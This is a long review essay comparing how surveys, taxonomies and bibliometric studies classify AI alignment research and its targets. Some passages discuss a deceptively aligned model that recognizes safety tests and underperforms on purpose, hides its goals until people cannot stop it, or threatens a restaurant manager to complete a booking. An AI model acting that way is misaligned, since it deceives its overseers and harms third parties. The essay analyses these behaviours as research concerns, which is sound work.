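Its categories also overlap. Goal misgeneralization is an example under "optimization pressure and failure modes", and misgeneralization appears again under "distributional shift". Steering isn't among the examples. The closest topic is probably model editing and unlearning, which covers "modifying or guiding" a model's knowledge, although steering often aims more to change how a model responds.

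The bigger limitation is that classifying agendas by topic doesn't show whether hundreds of people work on a topic or nobody does. The annual reviews estimate staff numbers and list agendas that produced nothing public that year, and the 2025 edition has a "graveyard" for agendas known to be inactive. Someone choosing a project would want to know that an idea had been abandoned, and preferably why.

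### A survey written by AI agents

By 2026, AI agents were writing surveys for other AI agents to use. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five agents try to train small language models out of ten failures, such as sycophancy and deception, one failure at a time. Before each team started, four "librarian" agents searched the web, read papers and wrote a shared survey. Each took one subarea:

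- general methods of safety post-training, including preference optimization, activation steering and unlearning
- methods for the particular failure, with its main papers, datasets and benchmarks
- why the failure arises and how researchers measure it
- recent work in neighbouring areas

These subareas overlap. A new way of using DPO against sycophancy could go under the first, second or fourth. But their purpose is to divide the reading among four agents, and the librarians check the survey for duplicates before adding an entry.

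Each entry is a short guide to reproducing one method, unlike the entries in most surveys written by people. It gives the training objective, the steps in order, the necessary settings and a note on when the method would help. The agents doing the research can add their findings to the survey during the experiments.

There is some evidence that having a survey helps. In a test on sycophancy without internet access, a team with a finished survey closed 29.4% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20.7% for a team without a survey. But Chen and colleagues ran each version only once for this comparison, and when they repeated a version, the results varied by more than this difference.

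They also had an agent use the literature to define between seven and ten families of methods for each failure, then measured how widely the teams explored them. If p_k is the share of recent methods in family k, and there are K families, the measure is

evenness = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k / log₂ K

The score is 1 when a team uses every family equally and 0 when it uses only one. The average stayed near 0.5, which is about what a team would score if it divided its work equally among three of the eight families.

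The result depends on how the agent drew up the families. If a team uses four of eight families equally, its evenness is 0.67. If the agent had treated the four unused families as one, the figure would be 0.86 for the same work. Any taxonomy used to measure the diversity of research has this problem, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

A survey could also make research less diverse. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. Agents that all read the same survey may be especially likely to follow the best-known approach, though human researchers do this too.

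Arb's compilers had failed to get a good taxonomy from AI the year before, but they wanted one that covered the whole field. The librarians had a much easier task because every method in their survey was meant to fix the same failure, which benchmarks could already measure.

### What each kind of review misses

Agent foundations has no obvious place in most academic surveys of alignment. Ji and colleagues' four areas all concern training, checking or governing a system, and Wang, Duan and colleagues' three groups are ways of changing a language model's answers. A theory of what an agent is does none of these things yet. Neither does research on whether an aligned agent that modifies itself will stay aligned ("tiling agents") or whether different minds will form similar concepts (natural abstractions). Much of this research appears as forum posts, so a survey of journals and conferences is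 unlikely to include it.

The annual reviews list all three, but they deliberately leave out misuse, policy and most work on general capabilities. They also miss research that its authors don't call alignment. The 2025 search would have missed a paper on preference optimization that used none of its three search terms, unless the paper was by one of the 120 researchers the search followed or appeared on someone's reading list. The reviews also omit private work and most ideas that haven't been written up as papers.

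The reviews contain little about results, even for the papers they include. The 2024 edition offers no comment on quality and links to one researcher's opinion instead. A developer choosing between PPO and DPO would learn that both belong to iterative alignment, an agenda with many critics, but not which one to use.

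## Do surveys agree on what is to be aligned, and to what?

Training, steering or filtering a model requires a target, but most of the schemes described so far include little about what it should be. Other surveys and philosophical papers sort alignment work by target, and they disagree on which target to use. Some choose a user's instructions, while others choose moral values or human flourishing. They also differ on whether to align a model's answers, a product in everyday use or the goals of a future superintelligent system. These choices determine which research a survey includes.

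### Six targets for one request

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished six alignment targets that people often confuse. The table shows how an assistant told to buy the cheapest flight to Rome on Friday might behave under each target, along with Gabriel's main objection to that target.

| Target | The assistant does what... | What it might do | Objection |
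|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person says | Buys the cheapest ticket, which has a 20-hour stopover | Literal obedience may not give people what they wanted |
| Expressed intentions | the person means | Buys a cheap ticket that arrives the same day | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Adds the expensive seat that the person usually ends up buying | Behaviour can reflect addiction, malice or low expectations |
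| Informed preferences | the person would want if rational and informed | Chooses another airline because of a planned strike | A rational, informed person can still want to do harm |
| Interests | is objectively best for the person | Advises against the trip because the person is ill | What is good for one person may wrong another |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Refuses to claim a student discount for someone who isn't a student | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

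Gabriel prefers values, partly because moral principles can combine the other targets. For example, a principle might require the assistant to follow a person's wishes unless doing so would harm someone else. Principles can also protect animals and future generations, which a user might not care about. He thinks developers can proceed without first discovering the true moral theory. The harder task, in his view, is to find a fair way of choosing principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept.

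*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. The paper instead defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and that aren't merely a means to something else. Someone who takes the train to reduce pollution is using a value, but someone who takes it because the station is nearby probably isn't. Researchers could therefore learn people's values by asking about their actual choices.

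*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses all six targets on Gabriel's list. It reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, although existing methods relied heavily on preferences. RLHF doesn't fit neatly under any of the six, because the labellers are often not the users. When paid labellers follow a company's guidelines, their choice between two answers partly reflects what the company wants.

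### Three levels of goal

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*, reduced the possible targets to three levels and sorted research on large models under them:

- Human instructions: the model can carry out the tasks that people give it. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of tasks with correct outputs. One dataset covered 1,616 tasks.
- Human preferences: the model also does the tasks in a way that people like, for instance by giving clear and friendly answers. It learns this from demonstrations, from people's comparisons or from another model's feedback.
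- Human values: the model applies principles about what is good for people in general. The principles may come from the helpful, honest and harmless standard, from social norms or from psychological theories of basic values.

Yao and colleagues consider values the most promising goal because a model trained on preferences has to infer what people care about. If labellers choose a long answer for one question and a short answer for another, their choices may not show whether they care about length, accuracy or something else. A sufficiently specific written principle could make this clear.

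The levels separate goals better than they separate methods. RLHF comes under preferences when labellers choose the better of two book summaries, but under values when they choose the less harmful of two answers, even though the algorithm can be the same. The tests also overlap. Yao and colleagues place TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully, under preferences, although honesty is part of their most common standard for values.

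The three goals can also conflict. Instruction-following is presented as the foundation for the more advanced goals, but a harmless model has to refuse some instructions. Progress on the highest goal can therefore make a model worse at the lowest, so it's misleading to treat the goals as successive levels.

### Aim, scope and constituency

In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) argues that even perfect agreement about morality would not settle what an aligned system should do. He imagines that philosophers have found the correct moral theory and engineers have built it into every household robot. A family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, but it never returns, because the theory requires it to help the world's poorest people instead. Baum therefore treats ethics, safety, legality and the user's intent as separate aims that can conflict.

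He uses three dimensions to describe what someone means by calling a system aligned. The aim is the kind of standard the system should meet. The scope is either the outcome or the execution, meaning how the system produced the outcome. The constituency is the individual or group whose standards count. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) had already pointed out that alignment research tended to assume a single human operator.

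In Baum's main example, Peter asks Adam, his AI assistant, to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant for their anniversary. Adam gets the table by threatening the shift manager. Suppose Peter approves of this.

| Aim | Scope | Constituency | Is Adam aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's intent | Outcome | Peter | Yes, because he gets the table |
| The user's intent | Execution | Peter | Yes, because he approves of the threat |
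| People's preferences | Outcome | A wider group | Perhaps not, because others may want someone else to have the table |
| Ethics | Execution | Society | No, because threatening the manager was wrong |

Most lists of alignment targets would miss the difference between outcome and execution, which matters when developers choose a training method. If they reward an AI assistant whenever a restaurant confirms a booking, the assistant gets the same reward for a successful threat as for a polite request, and a more reliable confirmation check wouldn't change that. The developers would have to judge the steps the assistant took, or forbid some of them.

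Baum recommends treating the three dimensions as independent, but his definition of ethical alignment requires a collective constituency and covers both outcome and execution. Choosing ethics as the aim therefore determines the other two dimensions.

His measure of alignment is also too simple because it depends only on the proportion of a system's behaviour that meets the chosen standard. If Adam makes 1,000 bookings and threatens one manager, 99.9% of the bookings may meet an ethical standard. An assistant that was slightly rude to one manager would get the same score. Developers would also need to know how serious each failure was.

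### Three ideals that may compete

Baum limits his scheme to artificial agents, so he doesn't ask what kind of thing we should align. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, think this question is behind much of the disagreement. They distinguish three ideals that differ in which properties make up the target and in what must have those properties.

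| Ideal | What developers try to align | Target | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour they can measure now | The developers' intentions | A chatbot invents facts |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | A social or moral standard from outside | A recommender system gets more clicks but makes users addicted |
| Takeover avoidance | What a future, highly capable system optimizes for | Goals that don't lead to a takeover | A system hides its goals until people can no longer stop it |

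If task reliability is the standard for alignment, Christiano's distinction between misalignment and incompetence disappears, and any output that falls short of the best possible performance is an alignment failure. Social judiciousness changes both what is to be aligned and what it is aligned to, because the same recommender system might be harmless in one setting and damaging in another.

The recommender system can succeed by one standard and fail by another, which shows only that the ideals differ. Jha and colleagues make the stronger claim that the ideals compete, so work meant to advance one can set back another.

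Their main example is reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. This would help prevent misinformation and so improve social judiciousness. But it also makes the model more competent, and may come with greater situational awareness, or knowledge of itself and its circumstances. A deceptively aligned model could use this knowledge to recognize a safety test, and might then deliberately perform badly to hide what it can do.

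Situational awareness could plausibly make a deceptive model more dangerous. The link between hallucinations and situational awareness is much less certain, because it depends on how developers reduce them. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gives false answers to 30 and says it doesn't know the other 10. Developers could teach it the correct answers to 20 of the questions it gets wrong, or teach it to say that it doesn't know them. Both methods reduce the false answers from 30 to 10. The first gives the model more facts, which may have nothing to do with its own situation. The second may require the model to recognize the limits of its knowledge, but this is still very different from recognizing that it is being tested.

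Fewer hallucinations could help people catch a deceptive model. If a model lies in 1% of its answers and makes honest mistakes in another 30%, about 3% of its false answers are lies. If honest mistakes fall to 10% of answers, that share rises to about 9%, so each false answer is stronger evidence of deception.

The argument may also be too broad. Reducing hallucinations would make a model with hostile goals more dangerous, but so would almost any other improvement in its abilities. Jha and colleagues say that reducing hallucinations may be undesirable without "specific countermeasures", so the conflict could disappear if developers improved their safeguards at the same time.

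### Argument without measurements

Jha and colleagues report no experiments of their own. They answer the objection that their claim needs data by saying that researchers must define the ideals before measuring trade-offs between them. This is a reasonable defence of their definitions, but it doesn't establish that the ideals conflict in practice. One question they leave for future research is how often methods that reduce hallucinations also increase abilities useful for scheming.

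They do cite some evidence for a different trade-off, in which a model might improve at mathematics but become less truthful. Their example is that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than GPT-4.5 on a test of facts about people. However, these models differed in many respects, so the comparison doesn't show that training on mathematics caused the extra hallucinations. They also cite Roytburg and Miller's study of citations between AI ethics and AI safety, but acknowledge that it can't show whether the ideals conflict.

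Jha and colleagues argue that improving one notion of alignment can worsen another, but they do not demonstrate this in a model. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, nevertheless cites them as showing it.

A more modest objection is that the ideals sometimes conflict but usually support one another. Jha and colleagues agree that some work can serve several ideals. Filtering training data, for instance, might reduce both social harms and the risk of takeover with little loss of useful ability. They say outside evaluations could help too, but warn that evaluators might test whether a model can copy itself when the main concern is demographic bias, or test for bias when the concern is takeover. They think anyone who claims the ideals mostly support one another needs to argue for it, and they had found no such argument in the published literature.

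This reply is only partly convincing. Choosing the wrong test wastes time and money, but testing whether a model can copy itself doesn't make it more biased. The ideals compete for resources, which is a weaker conflict than progress on one directly damaging another.

Jha and colleagues also argue that no single ideal can unify the three if an intervention can help one and harm another. But a single ideal can include trade-offs. If a drug helps a patient's heart but damages the kidneys, a doctor can still judge both effects by the patient's overall health. Under Baum's "all-things-considered" alignment, a system would similarly weigh several aims together, although he doubts it could satisfy all of them perfectly.

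They advise researchers who say that a method improves alignment to specify what they are aligning and to what, and this advice applies whether or not such conflicts are common. The EU AI Act, for example, mentions alignment with human intent, but Jha and colleagues complain that its discussion of auditing doesn't distinguish between the ideals. Testing for demographic bias is very different from testing for the ability to self-replicate.

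### When people are part of what changes

The schemes above all try to make AI fit some human standard. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, add "aligning humans to AI", by which they mean helping people to understand, criticize, work with and adapt to it. (A different Shen led the 2023 survey organized around outer and inner alignment.)

The review followed PRISMA, a set of guidelines for systematic reviews, and selected 411 papers from an initial 34,213. The papers were mainly from January 2019 to January 2024 and from research on language processing, machine learning and human-computer interaction. Thirteen researchers coded them. The review adopted Gabriel's list of six possible targets of alignment and, like him, chose values.

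The second direction includes studies of people as well as models, which a survey of training methods would probably omit. One study found that explanations of AI decisions, which developers had considered effective, didn't help people detect the AI's errors. Another found that writing with an AI assistant changed how people wrote and what they thought of writing.

"Aligning humans to AI" is an unfortunate name, though, because people can also adapt to a bad system. Job applicants might learn to use the phrases that a biased hiring program favours. They would then fit the program better, but it would be no fairer. Shen, Knearem and colleagues include criticism of AI in their definition, so they are not recommending such adaptation, but the word "aligning" could easily describe it too.

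They also compiled a list of 69 human values from a psychological theory and the papers in their sample. Some of these values, including loyalty and protecting the environment, were not examined in any of the papers. This is weak evidence that nobody was working on them, because the result depends on which keywords and venues they searched. They also note that papers often use different names for similar values.

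Großmann argues that "human values" do not define a single, permanent target for alignment. One reason is that if using AI changes people, it may also change the target, which he calls "performative target shift". For instance, if widespread use of AI made people more willing to let it act independently, they would judge later systems by a standard that earlier ones had helped to create.

Großmann also warns against choosing the target after seeing the results. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2000, as its users wanted. If Transformers later caused severe harm, someone who judged alignment by its consequences might call the original system misaligned, even though nobody could have foreseen the harm. Großmann wants people to fix the target in advance. His argument is a good reason to specify whose values count and when,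 but it doesn't make alignment with a specified target meaningless. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

Like Critch and Krueger, Großmann questions whether aligning each system separately is enough. The experiments he cites on groups of agents support his doubt only weakly, because they use different definitions of alignment and, as he acknowledges, none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

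### Two meanings of "positive alignment"

Jha and colleagues use "positive alignment" for the properties we want a system to have and "negative alignment" for the properties we don't want. They admit that the two are logically equivalent if we consider everything the system might do. In practice, the two differ because it is easier to check whether a model performs one task well than to check every way it might go wrong. They classify task reliability as positive and the other two ideals as negative.

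*Positive Alignment* also uses the phrase "positive alignment", but for AI that actively supports human and ecological flourishing while remaining safe. It uses "negative alignment" for preventing harm, and includes controllability, which it describes as making systems do what the user desires. Training a model to follow instructions reliably would therefore count towards negative alignment in this paper, although it is positive alignment for Jha and colleagues.

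When a student asks a chatbot for the answer to a mathematics problem, a correct answer is a success for positive alignment in the first sense. In the second sense, helping the student work out the answer might be better. But the paper warns that an AI that decides what is good for people could become paternalistic. It therefore recommends letting users and communities choose for themselves what flourishing means, so some students could choose a chatbot that just gives answers.

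This makes the target a mixture of two of Gabriel's categories, interests and informed preferences. The two can conflict. For example, someone may knowingly choose a chatbot that encourages them to avoid their friends, and letting them do so protects their freedom but doesn't ensure that they flourish.

*Positive Alignment* compares safety research with psychology before the rise of positive psychology, when the field concentrated on illness. It suggests that training AI towards flourishing might prevent problems such as sycophancy, instead of dealing with them one at a time. Its evidence for this comes from people, so the idea is still a hypothesis about AI.

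### How the goal selects the methods

How a survey defines the goal of alignment can determine whether it includes a whole area of research. Yao and colleagues include datasets of ordinary language tasks because following instructions is their first level of alignment. Under Christiano's definition, much of this work would count as improving competence rather than alignment. For someone concerned with AI takeover, it could increase the danger by making models more capable.

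Shen, Knearem and colleagues focus on models' outputs and leave out research on their intermediate representations, including sparse autoencoders and much of the work on activation steering. This is reasonable for a review of how people interact with AI, since users see a model's answers and not its activations. But it would be a serious omission in a review about avoiding AI takeover, because a deceptive model's answers may look acceptable.

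Some methods can serve several goals. *Positive Alignment* describes RLHF and DPO as not tied to any particular set of values, although developers use them mainly for safety. It treats filters and refusal training as inherently about preventing harm. Constitutional training could prohibit bad behaviour or encourage virtues, depending on the principles in its constitution. A survey of flourishing that included constitutional training would therefore need to examine the constitution's content as well as the training method.

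The choice of method can also limit which values a system can be given. Gabriel questions the assumption that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning maximizes a total reward, which suits moral theories in which the right action is the one that produces the most good. Rights are harder to represent. Suppose an action earns 5 points for each of the 100 people it helps and loses 50 points for violating one person's rights. The action gains 450 points overall, so a system that maximizes the total will take it. A larger penalty would prevent this violation, but the system would still violate the right if enough people benefited. Developers could instead forbid the action, but Gabriel notes that existing methods require people to specify such constraints fully in advance, and that the resulting systems tend to respect them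 only approximately.

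## Do the categories match the way researchers group themselves?

The schemes described so far come from people who chose categories and sorted research into them. Other researchers have instead used software to group similar texts, or traced who writes papers with whom. The groups they find only loosely match the written schemes. The sharpest division they report is between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies topics such as fairness, accountability and the harm that existing systems do. That division is probably real, but their method of measuring it exaggerates its size.

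### Five clusters of texts

Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected articles from the Alignment Forum and a preprint server and used software to group them by content. SPECTER, a language model trained on scientific papers and their citations, turned each article into a list of numbers, so that articles on related subjects would have similar lists.

Kirchner and colleagues then applied k-means clustering, which starts with a chosen number of centres, k, and assigns every article to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average position of its articles, then repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. They settled on five clusters and named them afterwards. The table compares these clusters with the headings of written surveys. Most of its examples come from *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, which adopted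 the five clusters.

| Cluster | Typical work | Closest heading in a written survey |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Safe reinforcement learning, reward learning, games such as CIRL | Part of "learning from feedback" in Ji and colleagues |
| Foundational work | Agent foundations, natural abstractions | "Theory" in Arb's annual index |
| Tool alignment | Language models, scalable oversight, interpretability | None |
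| AI governance | Rules and institutions for AI | "Governance" in Ji and colleagues |
| Value alignment | Working out human preferences and stopping systems from acting against them | "Value specification" in Everitt and colleagues |

Governance matches well, but the agent and tool clusters do not match the categories in most written schemes. Ji and colleagues put CIRL and scalable oversight together under learning from feedback and place interpretability under assurance. The clusters group CIRL with agents and the other two with tools. This division is closer to Eric Drexler's distinction, which Everitt and colleagues had reported in 2018. The line between agents and tools would be harder to draw now than in 2022, because language models, which were on the tool side, often work as agents.

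*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* lists adversarial training under both agent alignment and tool alignment, and cites one paper in both places. K-means would have put that paper in a single cluster. But articles that apply the same method to different systems can still end up in different clusters, so clusters of articles aren't a classification of methods.

### How many clusters are there?

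K-means always returns the number of clusters the researcher asks for, even if the texts have no natural divisions. To choose that number, Kirchner and colleagues tried different values and plotted how far the articles were from their cluster centres for each. They acknowledged that the choice had a "subjective component".

The distance keeps falling as k rises, so researchers usually look for the point where extra clusters stop helping much. But such a point can appear even when there are no clusters. If the articles were spread evenly along a line, going from one cluster to two would reduce the average squared distance to 25% of its original value. Three clusters would reduce it to 11%, four to 6% and five to 4%. A plot of these figures flattens quickly, which someone might mistake for evidence of three or four groups.

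The other settings matter too. *Whose fairness?* (2026) maps 692 abstracts on bias in AI using a different clustering method, which sets the number of clusters automatically. The method found four clusters with tuned settings and three with the default settings. For this check, the paper reports an adjusted Rand index of 0.36, where 1 means two groupings are identical and about 0 means they agree no more than chance. The five alignment clusters may not be as unstable, but this result is a good reason to run the same check on them.

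The sample also has problems. According to *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, the forum version of the study, six researchers had more than 60 articles each, so a cluster could partly reflect the vocabulary of a few prolific people. Kirchner and colleagues also had to correct the dataset after finding that an apparent decline in preprints in recent years was spurious. The paper's totals still don't match, since the cluster sizes add up to 3,201 articles but the counts for the forum and the preprint server add up to 2,845.

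The five clusters are therefore better evidence that the subfields differ in subject and vocabulary than that there are exactly five of them. Arb's compilers tried automated clustering for their 2025 index, were dissatisfied with the result, and kept a handmade taxonomy.

### What the search terms bring in

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, started from peer-reviewed research instead of forum posts. In November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage of a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". The search returned 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following references from 11 influential papers, including some preprints.

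They then read the papers and kept 383. They excluded a paper if it wasn't mainly about AI, if its stated motivation didn't include a need for safe AI, or if its contribution applied only to one narrow field. The table shows how many of the remaining papers addressed each risk. The counts add up to 475 because some papers addressed more than one.

| Type of risk | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
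| Noise and outliers | 110 | Wrong labels, corrupted inputs |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | Models too opaque for people to check |
| System misspecification | 66 | Wrong requirements, poor modelling choices |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | Goals that conflict with human preferences, mesa-optimization |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 | Agents that break safety limits while learning |
| Adversarial attacks | 49 | Inputs designed to fool a model, poisoned training data |
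| Non-stationary distributions | 47 | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | Resisting correction, self-modification |

Most of the papers used practical methods. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put 115 under applied algorithms, 86 under simulated agents, and 21 under mechanistic interpretability. Another 15 were philosophical, and only seven tested systems in the real world.

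Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than preventing human extinction, and that it continues the ordinary engineering practice of making technology reliable. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh adds that a narrow focus can lead the public to believe safeguards matter only in extreme situations.

The review establishes that many peer-reviewed papers deal with everyday failures and give safety as a reason, but it is much weaker evidence about how the whole field divides its effort. "Robust" is a common word in research on noisy data, so searching for it helps to explain why noise and outliers came first. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out all forum posts, although about half of the researchers in a 2022 survey called the Alignment Forum their main place for sharing work, according to *Unintentional AI safety research*.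 Self-modification and resistance to correction are standard subjects in agent foundations, so it isn't surprising that they come last in a sample of journals and conferences.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, a follow-up by the same researchers, shows how much the sample matters. It added 1,397 papers, mostly from a list of 35 laboratories and other organisations, to the original 383, and the most common risk became system misspecification. The categories had also changed slightly, but a sample with far more work from AI laboratories would probably contain proportionally less about noisy labels.

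The follow-up also compares these 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences. One of the two researchers labelled every paper from its title and abstract, once with its own field's categories and once with both fields' categories. Reward tampering and mesa-optimization appeared almost entirely in safety papers, while the use of algorithms to manage workers and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions appeared almost entirely in ethics papers. Both fields studied interpretability, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use.

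The language of AI safety and AI ethics papers has become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Another possible reason is that researchers in both fields now write about language models, which would give them a common vocabulary even if they still disagreed about what to do.

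### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied researchers as well as papers. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that weren't mainly about either field, which left 6,442.

Each paper received a score:

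score = safety keyword matches / all keyword matches

A paper with three safety matches and one ethics match would score 0.75. Roytburg and Miller call a paper "pure" safety if it scores 1, "pure" ethics if it scores 0, and mixed otherwise. By this measure, 45% of papers were pure safety, 46% were pure ethics and fewer than 10% were mixed.

The rule makes papers look purer than they are. A paper with only one keyword match always counts as pure, whatever it is about. A paper that gave equal attention to both fields and had two matches, each equally likely to be of either kind, would still count as pure half the time. Some of the keyword choices are also debatable, such as treating "honesty" as a safety term and "misinformation" as an ethics term. In a sample of 120, the language model's decisions about which papers to keep agreed with those of human annotators more than 90% of the time, but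 this test did not cover which field the papers belonged to.

Roytburg and Miller then linked people who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the sample. They report that 83.1% of the links joined people on the same side. If the two sides were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

Roytburg and Miller describe the links between the two sides as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, but that can't be right for the whole calculation. An author counts as pure safety only if all of that person's papers are pure safety. A pure safety author can't have written a paper with a pure ethics author, because it would have to score both 1 and 0. Every link must therefore involve someone with a mixed record, whom Roytburg and Miller must have assigned to one side. Of the 4,564 authors with at least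 two papers, 51% had mixed records.

Some of the separation also comes from the measure itself, because a joint paper contributes the same score to everyone who wrote it. Two people who had written only the same two papers would always have identical scores and count as evidence that researchers prefer their own side. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with shuffled labels or rearranged links. Neither comparison removes this effect, since the shuffled labels no longer come from the papers that people wrote together. Researchers probably do tend to stay on one side, but 83.1% likely overstates this tendency.

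The evidence that a few go-betweens connect safety and ethics needs similar care. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two sides, but the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the 58.0% figure falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors, but the same happens in both kinds of randomized network.

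The data on co-authorship distance suggest that the two groups are only partly separate. Five or fewer co-authorship steps connect 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, compared with 16.9% of mixed pairs (one safety author and one ethics author). If the labels were random, the figure for mixed pairs would be 21.5%, so there is some separation. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are connected within five steps, which means that ethics researchers are, on average, slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

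### Separate groups and incompatible aims

Even a perfect measure of co-authorship would not show why people work apart, because the same network could result from intellectual barriers, from social and institutional ones, or from people going to different conferences. Roytburg and Miller suggest two intellectual reasons. Some ethics researchers think that concern about extreme future risks takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, and some engineers find calls for justice or inclusion too vague to build into a model. But they conclude from the overlap in subjects that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual.

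Two groups can work separately without one's success harming the other. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, ethics researchers use autoencoders to study bias inside models, while safety researchers use them to find concepts that people can interpret. Neither project has to interfere with the other. But groups can also study the same subject for different reasons. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations so that someone can be held accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want them so that they can prevent the failure.

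Jha and colleagues, who distinguish three competing ideals of alignment, cite Roytburg and Miller as finding that each field mostly cites its own work. But Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead, because they considered citations a noisy sign of influence. Researchers who never write together may still read and cite one another.

The two papers also draw nearly opposite practical lessons from the same result. Jha and colleagues cautiously recommend that conferences separate the subareas of alignment and choose reviewers for each, so that reviewers understand the aims of the papers they judge. Roytburg and Miller want joint tracks and mixed review panels, and regard separate tracks as a symptom of the problem. Collaboration rates don't settle this disagreement, because they don't show whether mixed panels misjudge papers or whether specialist panels miss objections that the other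 field would have raised.

### Behaviour and internal representations

Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, see a different split, between behavioural and representational work, which is much the same as the division between black-box and white-box methods. They count RLHF, debate and output filters as behavioural, and sparse autoencoders and activation steering as representational. They claim that researchers are also split this way, into two communities that communicate little with each other.

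Reis and La Cava rely mostly on statements from other papers. They quote one complaint that researchers study inputs and internal components "rather independently", and another that interpretability has developed its own terminology, which makes collaboration harder. A third quotation describes isolated groups within behavioural evaluation, which shows fragmentation within only one side of the proposed divide. Reis and La Cava also note that many developers keep their models' weights private, which leaves outsiders with only behavioural methods. This may explain why some researchers use only one kind of method, but it doesn't show that they ignore people who use the other.

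They plot the number of articles that PubMed, a biomedical database, returns each year for "Artificial Intelligence alignment", but they don't count collaborations or citations between the two groups. The plot can show growth but not whether the field is divided, and the search might also pick up medical articles about using AI to align teeth or genetic sequences.

The 2022 clusters give the claim little support, since scalable oversight and interpretability both appear under tool alignment. But five clusters are a coarse division, and interpretability has grown a lot since then. A better test would use Roytburg and Miller's approach but, for each pair of co-authors, label each person using only papers written without the other. Otherwise, their joint papers could make them look alike.

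Reis and La Cava mainly recommend that developers combine methods that are likely to fail in different ways, and this advice doesn't depend on how researchers group themselves. They cite a study in which language models trained on medical misinformation did as well on standard medical benchmarks as models trained on clean data, so a purely behavioural test could have missed the problem. Looking inside the models might have revealed it, though Reis and La Cava caution that steering methods can be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Developers could test this by running both behavioural and internal checks on the same deliberately corrupted models.

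## Where do the same methods land in different schemes, and does it matter?

Advice to combine different kinds of methods is useful only if developers can tell which methods differ in ways that matter, and the schemes often conflict on this point. RLHF and constitutional AI share a top-level category in all six schemes in the table below, but adversarial training, debate and activation steering are grouped with different methods depending on the scheme.

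How a survey classifies a method matters little to someone looking for papers, but much more to a developer who takes one safeguard from each category and assumes that they won't all fail at once. That assumption is unsafe because methods in different categories can fail under the same conditions.

### Six methods in six schemes

A dagger marks a placement inferred from a scheme's definitions. The other placements come from the surveyors themselves.

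| Method | Shen and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Arb's 2025 index | Reis and La Cava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Outer alignment | Learning from feedback | Alignment† | Training-time† | Black-box safety† | Behavioural |
| Constitutional AI | Outer alignment | Learning from feedback† | Alignment† | Training-time† | Black-box safety | Behavioural† |
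| Debate | Outer alignment | Learning from feedback | Alignment | Training-time† | Make AI solve it | Behavioural |
| Adversarial training | Inner alignment† | Learning under distribution shift | Robustness | Training-time† | Black-box safety† | Behavioural† |
| Activation steering | Interpretability† | Assurance† | Alignment† | Inference-time | White-box safety (also black-box) | Representational |
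| Sparse autoencoders | Interpretability† | Assurance† | Monitoring† | Neither† | White-box safety | Representational |

Nineteen of the 36 placements have a dagger, and some are debatable. Steering fits awkwardly under interpretability in Shen and colleagues' scheme, because they say interpretability isn't directly aimed at alignment, while steering is usually meant to change behaviour. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, steering goes under alignment because they list research on steerable text generation there, as a way to make chatbots friendlier and more honest.

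Debate's classification is doubtful, although it isn't marked with a dagger. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it in their alignment chapter, but as a possible way to check whether a model's statements are true, which they would normally classify as monitoring.

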